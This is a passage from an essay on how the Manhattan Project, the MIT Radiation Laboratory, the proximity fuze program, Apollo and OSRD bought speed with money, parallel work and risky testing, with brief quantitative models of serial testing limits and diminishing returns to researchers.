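Book Summaries, an unsigned set of notes on Groves's memoir, says that he won this authority by threatening to recommend abandoning the project. The notes also say that the contractor Stone & Webster estimated that a job rated AA-3 would take three months less at AA-1. The estimate is third-hand and comes from a firm that wanted the higher rating, but it gives a rough idea of how much time that rating could save.

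Groves's officers used AAA ratings sparingly. By March 1946 they had issued about $77 million of them, equal to roughly 4% of what the project had spent by the end of 1945. The project still accounted for 41% of the value of AAA ratings across all war programs in the five months from October 1944. It also obtained several thousand directives, which were orders requiring a particular factory to make or deliver something ahead of other work.

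Other programs had to wait. In the summer of 1944, K-25 urgently needed blowers from Allis-Chalmers. After a meeting with representatives of the Navy and the Maritime Commission, the War Production Board moved about 300 machinists from the company's main plant to the one making the blowers. At the Duriron Company in Ohio, the project took about 95% of the capacity for machining alloy steel, which led to conflicts with producers of aviation fuel, ammunition chemicals and tire cord. The project once diverted a piece of equipment meant for the Soviet Union.

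The Manhattan District gives no estimate of what these programs lost. It wrote its history partly to show that the project had kept interference to a minimum, so the history probably understates the damage.

A high priority rating could move an order up a factory's queue, but it couldn't increase the factory's output, and it stopped helping when too many orders had the same rating. By the spring of 1944, Thordarson Electric in Chicago had more than 100 AAA orders from different parts of the bomb project, and each customer told the company that its job was the most important to the war. The factory could no longer use the rating to decide what to make first, so the Manhattan District scheduled nearly all of the plant's production for about a year.

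Substitution worked better when somebody had an idle stock of the right material. Y-12's magnets needed more copper than the project could take without seriously disrupting artillery shell production, so the Army borrowed silver, which also conducts electricity well, from the Treasury's large stores. It first asked for about 6,000 tons and eventually took about 14,700. But Y-12 was also short of electronic tubes, generators and regulators. There was no similar stockpile of these, and the shortages posed the greatest threat to Groves's deadline.

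Used equipment could also save months. When Los Alamos needed seventy machine tools in early 1944, manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The Army learned that the Brewster aircraft plant on Long Island was losing its contracts, stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from removing the tools, and got all seventy. Over the whole project, the Army acquired about 4,000 used machine tools and 5,000 new ones.

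### Electric power

The need for electricity helped determine where the Army built its plants. The Army planned to make plutonium at Oak Ridge as well, but the site had too little room and generating power for another large plant, and it was uncomfortably close to Knoxville. Hanford offered isolation, river water for cooling and power from the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams. The Army built the world's largest steam power station at Oak Ridge to supply K-25.

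The physicist Cameron Reed estimates from electricity records that the Oak Ridge site was using about 0.9% of the country's power by the end of the war, a huge amount for one site. The official history puts the share at one-seventh, which Wellerstein, citing Reed's work in a reply to a reader, thinks is far too high. Reed's estimate is more credible because it is based on the records.

The reliability of the power supply mattered at least as much as its size. Even a brief outage at Hanford could have been disastrous. In September 1944 the War Production Board ordered the Bonneville Power Administration to supply Hanford ahead of all its other customers in an emergency, regardless of their contracts, but no such emergency occurred.

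### The reactor that lost its reactivity

Hanford's first production reactor, B Reactor, was designed to be far more powerful than any earlier reactor. According to the Department of Energy's *B Reactor*, its design power was 250,000 kilowatts, compared with an initial 1,000 for the X-10 reactor. The American Society of Civil Engineers' page *Hanford B Reactor* says that most of the research behind the design was barely a year old. Construction began on 7 June 1943, and the reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 26 September 1944.

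It then gradually shut itself down, and after a while it started up again. Nobody knew why at first. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as uranium splits and absorbs neutrons very strongly. Xenon built up as the reactor ran, until too few neutrons were left to keep the reaction going. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could begin again. There had been little sign of this at X-10, probably because that reactor ran at too low a power to make much xenon.

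A chain reaction continues only if each fission produces, on average, at least one neutron that causes another fission. The Chicago physicists' design exceeded this requirement by only about 1%. Crawford Greenewalt, who coordinated DuPont's work with theirs, worried about that margin when he accepted the design in February 1943. According to Gosling, DuPont's engineers gave the reactor many more tubes for uranium than the physicists had asked for, and some physicists complained that this was too cautious.

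Loading the extra tubes with uranium produced enough additional neutrons to overcome the xenon. The reactor had 2,004 tubes in total, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford*, and about 500 of them were extras, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*. Greenewalt later recalled that this spare capacity was "the thing that saved us." The reactor was running smoothly by November.

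Without those tubes, DuPont might have had to rebuild the core. Stacking the graphite, fitting the top shield and connecting the pipes and controls had taken about three months the first time, and the other two reactors had essentially the same design. A similar delay, with radioactive graphite to remove first, could easily have pushed the first plutonium bomb past the summer of 1945. More research on small reactors might not have found the problem. DuPont's engineers saved the schedule by leaving room for a problem they couldn't predict, which used extra materials but added very little time.

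### What money could shorten

The *critical path* is the chain of steps, each waiting for the one before, that sets the earliest possible finish. The test device of July 1945 used plutonium, so its path on the materials side ran through Hanford:

| Step | Dates | Effect of more money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrate a chain reaction | Up to 2 December 1942 | Limited by supplies of uranium and graphite |
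| Choose a reactor design | October 1942 to February 1943 | Little, because the choice depended on Fermi's measurements |
| Acquire the site | December 1942 to mid-1943 | Shortened it, as the Army settled with landowners out of court to save time |
| Build B Reactor | June 1943 to mid-August 1944 | Shortened it through higher pay and priority for supplies, though the final steps had to follow one another |
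| Start the reactor and overcome the xenon | September to November 1944 | Shortened it, because DuPont had already paid for spare tubes |
| Irradiate the first uranium | Late September to 25 December 1944 | None once the reactor was built |
| Let the uranium lose radioactivity and extract the plutonium | From late December 1944 | None for the weeks of waiting, some for the extraction |
| Collect enough plutonium for a test | Early 1945 to July 1945 | Shortened it, by paying for three reactors instead of one |

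The first irradiated uranium came out of the reactor just under 25 months after DuPont was told to start designing the works. Building the reactor took more than half of that time. The Army saved time mainly by paying to start steps before the previous ones had finished. It brought in DuPont before Fermi's experiment, and DuPont began the water-cooling plant long before it started on the reactor core. If the physics had turned out to be wrong, much of this money would have been wasted.

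Delays off the critical path held up the project much less. In the summer of 1943, DuPont had too few workers and no final blueprints for the chemical separation plants, so it stopped work on them and moved everyone to B Reactor. The first two separation buildings were nonetheless ready in December 1944, the month the first irradiated uranium came out of the reactor, so spending more to avoid the interruption would have gained almost nothing.

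For uranium, extra money could buy more racetracks for Y-12, but K-25 had to wait for a working barrier. Conant's hope of a uranium bomb in 1944 failed, but Bush's more cautious forecast was nearly right. In December 1942 he told Roosevelt that bombs might be possible in the first half of 1945 and were unlikely sooner. The project exploded its first bomb about two weeks after that period ended. Bush's report had itemised $500 million of spending, and by the end of 1945 the project had spent nearly four times that much. Most of the additional money seems to have gone on keeping to his date as requirements grew and plants failed, and very little on finishing early.

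## Testing, redesign and the time they took

The Army got its plutonium sooner by building three reactors instead of one, but it couldn't be sure a plutonium bomb would work until Los Alamos exploded one. Tests like this are harder to speed up than most research. A test can't start until the hardware is built, and a shell takes the same time to reach its target however many people work on the test. Engineers use the result to decide what to try next, so they often can't start a new design until they know how the last one failed.

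### The serial-time formula

Suppose a project takes 20 months, and six of them go on tests that nobody can shorten. If extra staff made all the other work ten times faster, the remaining 14 months would shrink to 1.4, and the project would take 7.4 months. The tenfold improvement has made the project only 2.7 times faster. In general, if s is the share of the original time that can't be shortened and k is the speed-up of the rest, then

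speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

In this example s is 0.3 and k is 10. However large k becomes, the six months of tests remain, so the gain cannot exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3-fold. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, and it also applies to AI-driven research wherever an experiment has to run in real time.

| Share that can't be shortened (s) | Rest 2 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Ceiling |
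| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The ceiling assumes a fixed number of tests. A project with n rounds, each with design time d and test time t, takes n × (d + t), and s is t / (d + t). Faster design work can't bring the total below n × t, but better analysis might reduce n. Say the 20-month project consisted of ten two-month rounds. With design ten times faster and only five rounds, it would take 3.7 months, a 5.4-fold speedup compared with the 3.3-fold ceiling.

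Managers can also run tests side by side, combine several into one, or send equipment out before testing is complete. The four programs did all of these things. Nobody recorded s for any of the programs, so the formula can't reproduce their schedules. It does help explain why managers took some large risks.

### Radar in the air

A radar that worked on the MIT roof could still fail in an aircraft, where it had to fit into a small space and cope with echoes from the ground and sea. According to the National Defense Research Committee's 1946 report on radar, on 7 February 1941 the Rad Lab's first set for aircraft could follow a small plane out to two and a half miles. By March, when the laboratory installed the set in an Army bomber, its range was six miles.

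By the end of the war the Army and Navy each kept a flight-test unit for the Rad Lab. The Navy's had 35 aircraft and 138 people, and the Army's had 60 aircraft and 166 people. The 95 aircraft, about one for every 12 or 13 of the lab's scientists and engineers, let many projects run flight tests at the same time, although each project still had to wait for its own results.

The flights also changed what the laboratory worked on. On 27 March 1941, a team testing a radar for night fighters diverted to the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, and the set detected surfaced submarines three miles away. Finding submarines hadn't been one of the laboratory's original priorities, but by that autumn it had at least five projects for detecting ships and submarines from the air, partly because of this flight and partly because Britain had asked for them.

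Other tests showed that an idea needed a different design. Luis Alvarez wanted a controller on the ground to use a gun-aiming radar to guide pilots down by radio in bad weather. In the first trials, the radar sometimes picked up the aircraft's reflection from the ground and showed the aircraft below the runway. The laboratory replaced the radar with three, two of which used a shorter wavelength and narrow beams. It tested one complete system in England in 1943, and the design succeeded.

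Development of the gun-aiming radar itself went more smoothly. Boston had too little air traffic to test automatic tracking properly, so David Griggs, a Harvard geologist, flew his own light aircraft around Cambridge as a target. The set tracked him from the MIT roof on 31 May 1941. The laboratory then put a version in a truck, and the Army evaluated it in February 1942 with more than sixty tracking runs. On 2 April, ten months after the roof demonstration, the Army ordered 1,256 sets. The production model, the SCR-584, was essentially a copy of the truck version, so the radar needed very little redesign.

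### From prototype to factory

At the end of 1940, some of the Rad Lab's staff thought the group could finish the basic research in nine to twelve months and then disband. They expected to build a rough working model of each radar and give it to a manufacturer, which would do the rest. According to the National Defense Research Committee report, this worked in very few cases, mostly with Western Electric, which could call on Bell Telephone Laboratories.

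Most other companies had never made anything similar. A factory could copy the dimensions of a prototype and still produce a set that didn't perform like it. Many of the parts were new, including vacuum tubes, insulating materials and the metal pipes that carried microwaves. Somebody had to design each part for production and find a company to make it. A lock manufacturer made the pipes, and a car manufacturer made precision mounts for the SCR-584's aerial. There was also no equipment for testing the radars, so the laboratory had to develop it and get it into production separately.

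The laboratory therefore stayed involved until equipment reached the field. It trained company engineers, checked their drawings and tested samples from their production lines. In later projects, the manufacturer's engineers joined almost from the start, so they could work on production problems before the prototype was finished. One of the report's examples of outstanding speed is Philco, which took a laboratory set to full-scale production in nine months with extensive help from the Rad Lab.

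Lee DuBridge, the Rad Lab's director, helped write the report, and he and his coauthors had a reason to stress how much help manufacturers needed. Early in the war, some industrial members of the committee that supervised the laboratory had opposed its expansion because they thought it was intruding on industry's work. But the dates support DuBridge's side. At the end of 1941, nearly a year after the first echoes from the MIT roof, no American microwave radar was in combat use. By June 1943, the Army and Navy had received nearly 6,000 sets designed by the laboratory, and factories were making more than 2,000 a month.

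Gross and Sampat quote Conant's view that the basic problem of mobilising science was to link laboratories, pilot plants and factories to one another and to the battlefront. OSRD spent more of its resources on development as the war went on. A larger research staff would have produced more prototypes, but the factories might not have been ready for them.

### Sending out unfinished equipment

Neither the military's research groups nor its purchasing agencies were set up to supply a few dozen copies of a new device quickly. The research groups considered their work done once they had demonstrated a device, while the purchasing agencies wanted a standard design for mass production. To fill this gap, NDRC authorised a model shop in September 1941, which became the Research Construction Company. Ten days after Pearl Harbor, the Army ordered fifty harbour-surveillance radars from the shop. It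 finished the order during 1942, and five of the sets went into combat in the North African landings that November.

The Rad Lab called these small production runs "crash" programs. It built some of the sets itself, and by August 1945 the lab and the model shop had supplied about $25 million of equipment, less than 2% of the value of all the radar the lab had designed. These sets mattered because they arrived early. In the summer of 1943 the Army ordered 100 long-range warning radars from General Electric, which didn't expect to deliver any before early 1945. The Rad Lab built five by hand, and the first reached the English coast in January 1944. Five months later it helped direct fighters during the Normandy landings.

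The crash sets went out before anyone had tested them fully, so the laboratory sent some of their builders to install them, fix faults and work out how to use them. Teams overseas held weekly conferences with MIT by teletype, and new parts sometimes arrived within a week of a request. The National Defense Research Committee report estimates that each person in the field kept three to five people at MIT busy. At that rate, the British Branch's staff of about 100 would have kept 300 to 500 people at MIT busy.

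This moved part of the testing to the battlefield, where soldiers could use a set while scientists were still improving it. It saved months, but it depended on having experts to send and commanders who wanted the equipment. One of the five warning radars went to Saipan, in the Pacific, and sat in crates for months because local commanders saw little need for it. They changed their minds after Japanese aircraft flew in below the existing radar's coverage and destroyed American bombers on the ground. The set was not fully working until early January 1945.

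Even a large effort couldn't produce a complex system quickly. In early 1944 the Navy asked the Rad Lab for an airborne radar that could send its picture to a ship. At its peak the project used about a fifth of the laboratory's technical staff time, and nine of the laboratory's eleven divisions contributed. The first production system still took 13 months, and the first fully equipped aircraft carrier was ready only as the war ended.

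### The proximity fuze

Sending out half-tested equipment would have been much more dangerous with the proximity fuze, because a faulty one could explode a shell inside the gun. OSRD's Section T, under the physicist Merle Tuve, began work on the fuze in August 1940. A fuze had to contain a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, survive the shock of firing, and explode the shell within about 70 feet of an aircraft. The Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes* names reliability and simplicity as the main requirements. "VT", for "variable time", was a cover name.

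Nobody could work out on paper which glass, filament or wax would survive being fired from a gun, so the engineers fired them. Tuve's group had a test field in Maryland where it could shoot shells straight up and recover them. The early trials of complete fuzes took place over water, which reflected the radio waves as a shell came down. Later trials gradually became more like combat:

| Date | Trial | Result |
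| --- | --- | --- |
| By September 1941 | First complete fuze to work | Operated at the end of its flight |
| By January 1942 | Further test firings | 52% success, and the Navy ordered production |
| April 1942 | Firing at a full-size aircraft hung from a balloon | The target triggered the fuze |
| August 1942 | USS Cleveland against radio-controlled aircraft | All three targets destroyed by four bursts on the first day |
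| January 1943 | Combat near Guadalcanal | First Japanese aircraft shot down |

The 52% figure comes from NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, and most of the dates come from *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history by Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that took over Section T's work. The first complete fuze worked about 13 months after the program began. It took another 16 months, more than half of the total time, to improve, test, manufacture and deliver the fuze for combat.

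The Navy saved time by ordering production when nearly half the fuzes were still failing. This was reasonable because a ship's guns fire many shells at an attacking aircraft, and a dud wastes only one shell. Kolakowski, in *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History*, reports that fuzes from the first pilot production worked 70% of the time.

For safety, the standard was far stricter. The program allowed no more than one shell in a million to burst at the muzzle. Test firings could hardly prove this. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing no bursts in n rounds would be

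(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

This falls to 5% only when n reaches about three million. The program used 1.8 million fuzes for testing during the whole war, and it had fired only a small fraction of those when the first fuzes went to the fleet. The engineers therefore relied heavily on tests of individual parts. One safety switch used mercury to keep the firing circuit disabled until the spin of a fired shell drove the mercury out. Inspectors spun sample switches to time this, and handled others roughly, then X-rayed them for damage. They could run these tests in large numbers without a gun, so the tests were much easier to speed up with more staff than firing tests were.

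A design could pass its firing trials and still be impossible to make in quantity. Between 1940 and 1942, Section T had five companies develop tubes tough enough for the fuze. Tuve wrote in 1944 that all five designs had worked in fuzes, but the results in production were very different:

| Company | Result in production |
| --- | --- |
| First | Never got beyond laboratory quantities after two years of expensive pilot production |
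| Second | At most 4,000 a day |
| Third | At most 20,000 a day |
| Fourth | 260,000 a day |
| Fifth | Two million tubes, set aside because their quality varied too much |

If Section T had chosen one company on the basis of its firing trials, it could easily have chosen the wrong one and lost a year or more. It paid all five, so their production trials ran at the same time instead of one after another, but several factories' work was wasted. Carnegie Science counts more than 40 industrial and academic contractors on the fuze before the August 1942 trials.

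Testing continued after production began. In October 1942 factories made 500 fuzes a day for ships, and the Navy flew 10% of each day's fuzes back from California to its proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia. Dahlgren worked day and night throughout the war. Its average weekly firings rose from 600 in 1942 to 2,375 in 1945, according to Kolakowski. About 8% of the 22 million fuzes produced were used in tests. The wartime program could pay for more guns, shells and range staff, so testing grew with production and didn't delay it for long.

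The trials sometimes took longer to arrange than to carry out. The Navy had set aside three days for the USS Cleveland to fire at the radio-controlled aircraft. When the ship ran out of targets on the first day, critics complained that the researchers had wasted the other two days of a warship's time.

### The plutonium bomb's first design fails

Los Alamos originally planned to use the same basic method for uranium and plutonium bombs. A gun inside the bomb would fire one piece of the material into another, and together they would be large enough to explode. The two pieces had to meet quickly, because if a stray neutron started the chain reaction too soon, the bomb would blow itself apart with only a small part of its intended force.

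Some plutonium nuclei split on their own, which releases neutrons. The first samples, made in tiny amounts with particle accelerators, suggested that a fast enough gun would work. In the spring of 1944 a group under the physicist Emilio Segrè measured plutonium from X-10, the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, and found that its nuclei split on their own at a much higher rate. Plutonium that stays in a reactor can absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which splits on its own far more often. Hanford's plutonium would contain even more plutonium-240. By July, Oppenheimer had accepted that no practical gun would be fast enough.

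Seaborg had raised the possibility of plutonium-240 in 1943, but nobody could measure how much a reactor would produce until one had produced some. The X-10 reactor made its first plutonium at the end of that year. More physicists at Los Alamos before then could have done more calculations, but they would still have had no reactor-made plutonium to measure.

The alternative was implosion, which used explosives to squeeze plutonium from all sides. A small group had worked on it since 1943, when most of the laboratory thought it was unlikely to work. In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around implosion. He created one division for the physics of the bomb, under Robert Bacher, and another for the explosives, under the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky. The change took only weeks because the experts were already at one site and Oppenheimer could move them between groups. Work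 on the uranium gun continued separately with a smaller staff.

The reorganised laboratory still needed experiments, because the explosion had to squeeze the plutonium almost perfectly evenly and theory alone couldn't show whether it would. The teams fired many trial assemblies without plutonium and used several methods in parallel to see what happened inside them. They chose a fairly conservative design around the end of February 1945, seven months after giving up the plutonium gun.

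These trials could check the parts but not the whole bomb. Two days before the full test, an experiment with a dummy bomb seemed to show that the design would fail. The theorist Hans Bethe spent the night checking the analysis and concluded that the measurement couldn't have distinguished a good implosion from a bad one. The scientists knew no more about their bomb than they had before the experiment, and they went ahead with the full test.

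Oppenheimer and his colleagues were confident enough in the uranium gun to use it without a full test, which would also have consumed the only bomb's worth of uranium they had. They thought a test of the implosion design was essential. Groves worried about losing scarce plutonium if the explosion failed, so the Army ordered a steel container weighing more than 200 tons to catch the plutonium. By the time of the test, Hanford was producing enough plutonium that the project didn't use the container.

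Kenneth Bainbridge, who had come from the Rad Lab, began planning the Trinity test in the spring of 1944, before the laboratory knew it would need implosion. His team rehearsed in May 1945 by detonating about 100 tons of ordinary explosive to calibrate its instruments. The test took place on 16 July and released energy equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT, more than most of the scientists had predicted.

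The redesign and its test took a year from Oppenheimer's decision, but they probably delayed the first plutonium bomb by much less. B Reactor didn't start until September 1944, and the laboratory would have had to wait until 1945 for enough plutonium whatever design it chose. If Hanford had finished a year earlier, the implosion work would have determined when the bomb was ready. Speeding up a crash program's factories can easily make its experiments the slowest part.

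### The F-1 engine

Apollo's engineers also had to replace designs that failed, and testing each replacement meant firing a very large engine. The first stage of the Saturn V used five F-1 engines. Each produced 1.5 million pounds of thrust, as much as the whole cluster of engines von Braun's group had begun studying in 1957. Inside an engine that size, small pressure waves could grow within a fraction of a second until they destroyed it, a problem called combustion instability. It wrecked an F-1 on its test stand in June 1962.

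Engineers didn't understand the process well enough to calculate how to prevent the instability, so they changed the injector, the plate that sprays fuel and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber, and fired the engine again. One successful firing proved little because the instability was unpredictable, and an engine might run well several times before failing.

The engineers set off a small explosive charge inside the chamber while the engine was running, and instruments recorded how quickly the resulting disturbance died away. A single firing could now show whether a change had helped, whereas waiting for a natural failure might have taken dozens of firings. The final injector had metal baffles to break up the waves and could suppress a disturbance in about a tenth of a second.

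Even so, the usual estimate is that solving the problem took about 2,000 full-scale tests. The main effort ran from late 1962 to 1966, so this would be more than one test a day on average. NASA and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, could do this only because they had several test stands and could accept damage to engines. The explosive charges are an example of how a better experiment can reduce the time needed to solve a problem without making any single test faster.

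### Testing the whole Saturn V at once

Von Braun's team had learned to test rockets one stage at a time, so that if a rocket failed, engineers would know roughly where to look. It flew the earlier Saturn I four times with dummy upper stages, starting in October 1961, before launching it with a live second stage in January 1964. But the Saturn V had three stages, and testing it this way would have used up several rockets and a lot of time before one could carry a crew.

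George Mueller took charge of NASA's human spaceflight programs in September 1963. That month two experienced NASA engineers told him the chance of reaching the Moon by the end of the decade was about one in ten. On 1 November he ordered "all-up" testing, in which the first Saturn V would fly with all its stages live and an Apollo spacecraft on top. Many of von Braun's engineers thought this was reckless.

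All-up testing requires fewer test rounds, which shortens the part of the schedule that extra staff can't. It also makes a failure more damaging, because a fault in the first stage could destroy the upper stages before anyone learned how they performed. The policy therefore depended on thorough ground tests of each engine and stage, which could run in parallel at different sites.

The first Saturn V flew successfully on 9 November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook badly, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third-stage engine failed to restart. NASA traced the faults, tested the fixes on the ground and put astronauts on the next Saturn V, which sent Apollo 8 around the Moon in December. The first Moon landing came on just the sixth Saturn V flight.

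The decision may have saved as much as 27 months, based on a rough comparison with the Saturn I, which took that long to go from its first flight to its first with a live second stage. At that pace, a Saturn V first launched in November 1967 would not have flown with a live second stage until February 1970, after Kennedy's deadline. The comparison probably exaggerates the saving, because NASA would have hurried and could have launched a simpler first version earlier. But von Braun, who had doubted the plan, later wrote in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that the landing couldn't have happened as early as 1969 without it.

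### The 1967 fire

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside an Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad. NASA hadn't classed the exercise as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. But the cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure and a lot of flammable material. A fire started, probably from an electrical fault, and spread within seconds. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the hot gas held it shut, and all three men died.

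NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft without a fire like this, so years of successful tests had given false reassurance. The investigation also found poor wiring and workmanship. NASA and North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, redesigned the hatch to open outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, and used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin on the launch pad.

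NASA had planned Apollo's first crewed flight for 21 February 1967, but it took place on 11 October 1968, nearly 20 months late. It is hard to say how much the fire delayed the Moon landing. In the meantime, NASA kept testing without astronauts, flying the Saturn V twice and the lunar lander once. The lander was also behind schedule and didn't carry a crew until March 1969, so the astronauts would have had to wait for it even if the spacecraft had been ready in 1967.

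## What the extra effort produced, and what failed

Money and staff grew many times over in all four programs, but it's much harder to tell whether results grew as fast. Patents are the closest thing to a common measure of output, because researchers can count them before, during and after each program.

NASA's patents grew a little more slowly than its budget. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) counts 21 patents in 1961 that NASA owned or had funded, and 256 in 1969. That is about 12-fold growth in eight years, or a doubling every 27 months. NASA's budget grew 8-fold between 1961 and 1966, doubling every 20 months. Some lag is normal, because an invention usually takes years to become a patent. But by the mid-1970s NASA's spending had fallen by more than half, while its patents stayed between about 150 and 300 a year. Patents per dollar rose as the program shrank, which is a reason to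 doubt that patents measure what NASA was achieving.

### Inventions under OSRD contracts

For *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat transcribed the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts, which went to 461 contractors. The contractors reported 7,910 inventions, about 3.5 per contract, and obtained 2,637 patents on them. Patents from other records, mostly the Manhattan Project's, bring the total to 3,137.

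At the wartime peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share and nearly twice the share at the height of the Cold War. The subjects also changed. Radar accounted for 6.6% of OSRD's patents, compared with 0.2% of American patents between 1933 and 1940. For nuclear energy, the shares were 4.0% and 0.1%.

By Bush's estimates, the government's own scientific agencies spent $69 million on research in 1940, and OSRD spent $167 million in 1945. If the agencies' budgets stayed the same, total spending in 1945 was 3.4 times the 1940 level, while the government's share of patents grew more than fivefold. By this rough measure, output kept up with input. But the calculation leaves out the armed forces' laboratories and the Manhattan Project, so the true growth in input was larger, perhaps much larger. The government's share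 of patents would also have risen if private companies had filed fewer. The patent record therefore doesn't show whether a research dollar bought more or less during the war than before it.

### What patents miss

About two-thirds of the inventions that OSRD's contractors reported never became patents. Contractors had to report every invention before they could settle a contract, so many of these were probably minor. But some important medical work also stayed out of the patent record. Medical researchers had strong norms against patenting, and penicillin was already a known substance, so companies could hope to patent little more than ways of making it. Patent counts might therefore understate medical advances relative to work on technologies such as radar.

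NASA's patent count has a different gap because the agency's administrator could waive its right to own inventions made under its contracts and let contractors keep the patents. Kantor and Whalley warn that this may cause large errors in their patent figures, and they also use contract spending as a measure.

Secrecy is also a problem, since a patent normally publishes the invention. OSRD's public records didn't include the Manhattan Project's patents, and Gross and Sampat found 388 of them only through a list someone had obtained with a public records request. Records from the Army's legal office added 36 applications, only eight of which had become patents.

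The most serious problem is the civilian research that didn't happen. By October 1941, OSRD's work already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists, according to Irvin Stewart's figures, which Gross and Sampat cite. Stewart also thought companies might have made some of their OSRD inventions later anyway. Counting patents attributes those inventions to OSRD without subtracting what the same people would have invented in peacetime.

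In Gross and Sampat's data, patents without government funding changed by almost the same amount between 1940 and 1944 in places with a lot of OSRD research as in places with less. OSRD therefore doesn't seem to have displaced private invention locally, but if the war reduced private invention everywhere, this comparison wouldn't detect it.

### Technology clusters after the war

OSRD closed soon after the war, but some of its effects took decades to appear. To study these effects, Gross and Sampat divide the country into *clusters*, each of which is one field of technology in one county. They measure a cluster's exposure by the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD funded, and compare patenting from 1930 to 1970 in more and less exposed clusters.

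Gross and Sampat's main example is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, which includes MIT and Harvard. OSRD funded 45.5% of the county's 1941–48 patents in communications, a category that includes microwave radar. (They call these electronics patents in their introduction.) Patenting in this category rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back to its prewar level, and by 1965 was more than ten times that level. The county produced only about 475 communications patents in 1941–48, so the prewar figure was probably a handful a year. Its patenting of all kinds only doubled during the war.

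The national pattern is similar but much weaker. By 1970, the clusters most exposed to OSRD produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. Before 1940, more exposed clusters had grown no faster than less exposed ones, which makes it less likely that OSRD had picked places that were already growing faster.

The gap between clusters could have widened without a national gain, because some companies moved their research into the exposed clusters from elsewhere, and patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD research. To look for a national effect, Gross and Sampat compare the United States with Britain and France. In the fields with the most OSRD funding, American patenting rose over 50% more after the war than patenting in the other two countries. This suggests that the United States gained overall, but the war had damaged Britain and France far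 more, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened in the United States without OSRD.

Much of the growth came from new companies and from companies moving in from other places or fields. It didn't come mainly from OSRD's own contractors or from inventions that cited OSRD's patents. The effect was about twice as large in counties with a leading university, and it was similar whether the government later funded a large or a small share of a cluster's patents. Gross and Sampat conclude that OSRD brought together enough skilled people and companies for the clusters to keep growing without it.

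But the effect appeared only in the 5% of counties that had produced the most patents in the 1930s. OSRD's money strengthened places that already had many inventors and did little to create new centres. Fields such as electronics may also have been about to grow quickly in those places anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that OSRD chose problems for their military urgency, with little thought for later commercial value. That is a good answer for radar-jamming equipment, but it can't rule out the possibility in general. They are cautious about applying the result today, when research is larger and more global, and they note that many later attempts to create technology hubs have disappointed.

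### The duplication effect

Even if OSRD had left a perfect count of its results, extra researchers wouldn't necessarily have increased them in proportion. Two groups working on the same problem may find the same answer, and the second discovery adds little. This loss of output per researcher as more people work on the same problems at the same time is the *duplication effect*. A simple formula for it is

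Y = A × N^λ

where Y is the output in a given period, N is the number of researchers, and A stands for everything else, including equipment and existing knowledge. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the output. Economists who model growth usually assume that λ is between 0 and 1, so that each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

If A stays the same, the growth factor of output is the growth factor of researchers raised to the power λ. The Rad Lab's scientific staff grew 59-fold, doubling every 9.7 months, which gives the following results:

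| λ | Growth factor of output | Output per scientist, compared with the start | Doubling time of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59 | 100% | 9.7 months |
| 0.75 | 21 | 36% | 13 months |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 13% | 19 months |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 5% | 39 months |

The difference between 7.7 and 21 is large, so a forecast of what extra researchers will achieve depends heavily on λ. The histories of the four programs don't provide a value for it. Estimating λ would require counting the same kind of output at two staff levels while equipment and knowledge stayed the same, but at the Rad Lab staff, equipment and knowledge all changed at once. A λ of about 0.83, calculated from the thirtyfold rise in Middlesex County's patents and the 59-fold rise in scientists, would be meaningless because the patents came from the whole county and the prewar figure dates from before the laboratory existed.

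A similar loss can occur even when nobody copies anybody else. Suppose a government needs one working method, and each approach has an independent 30% chance of success. One approach succeeds 30% of the time. With eight, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%

Eight times the effort has made success only 3.1 times as likely, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.55 in the formula. The extra approaches may still be worth the money in an emergency.

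The value of λ also depends on what you count as output. OSRD's malaria program tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Testing was easy to divide, so the number of tests could rise almost in proportion to the staff, but the number of useful drugs couldn't. The program's best new drug, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war, so soldiers took atabrine, a German drug that was already on sale before the war. The program's most useful wartime result was better evidence about atabrine. Many soldiers had refused it because of its side effects, until researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective and General MacArthur more or less ordered his troops to take it. By 1944 malaria cases had fallen sharply.

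### Penicillin from chemists and from mould

OSRD's best-known failure was its attempt to make penicillin chemically. The medical committee concentrated its research on synthesis because it regarded fermentation, which meant growing penicillin from mould, as mainly a production problem. The chemists ran into unexpected difficulties both in working out the molecule's structure and in finding a way to build it. Gross and Sampat, citing an earlier history of the program, also blame poor sharing of information between British and American researchers. The chemists also couldn't get enough natural penicillin for their experiments, so their progress depended partly on the success of fermentation.

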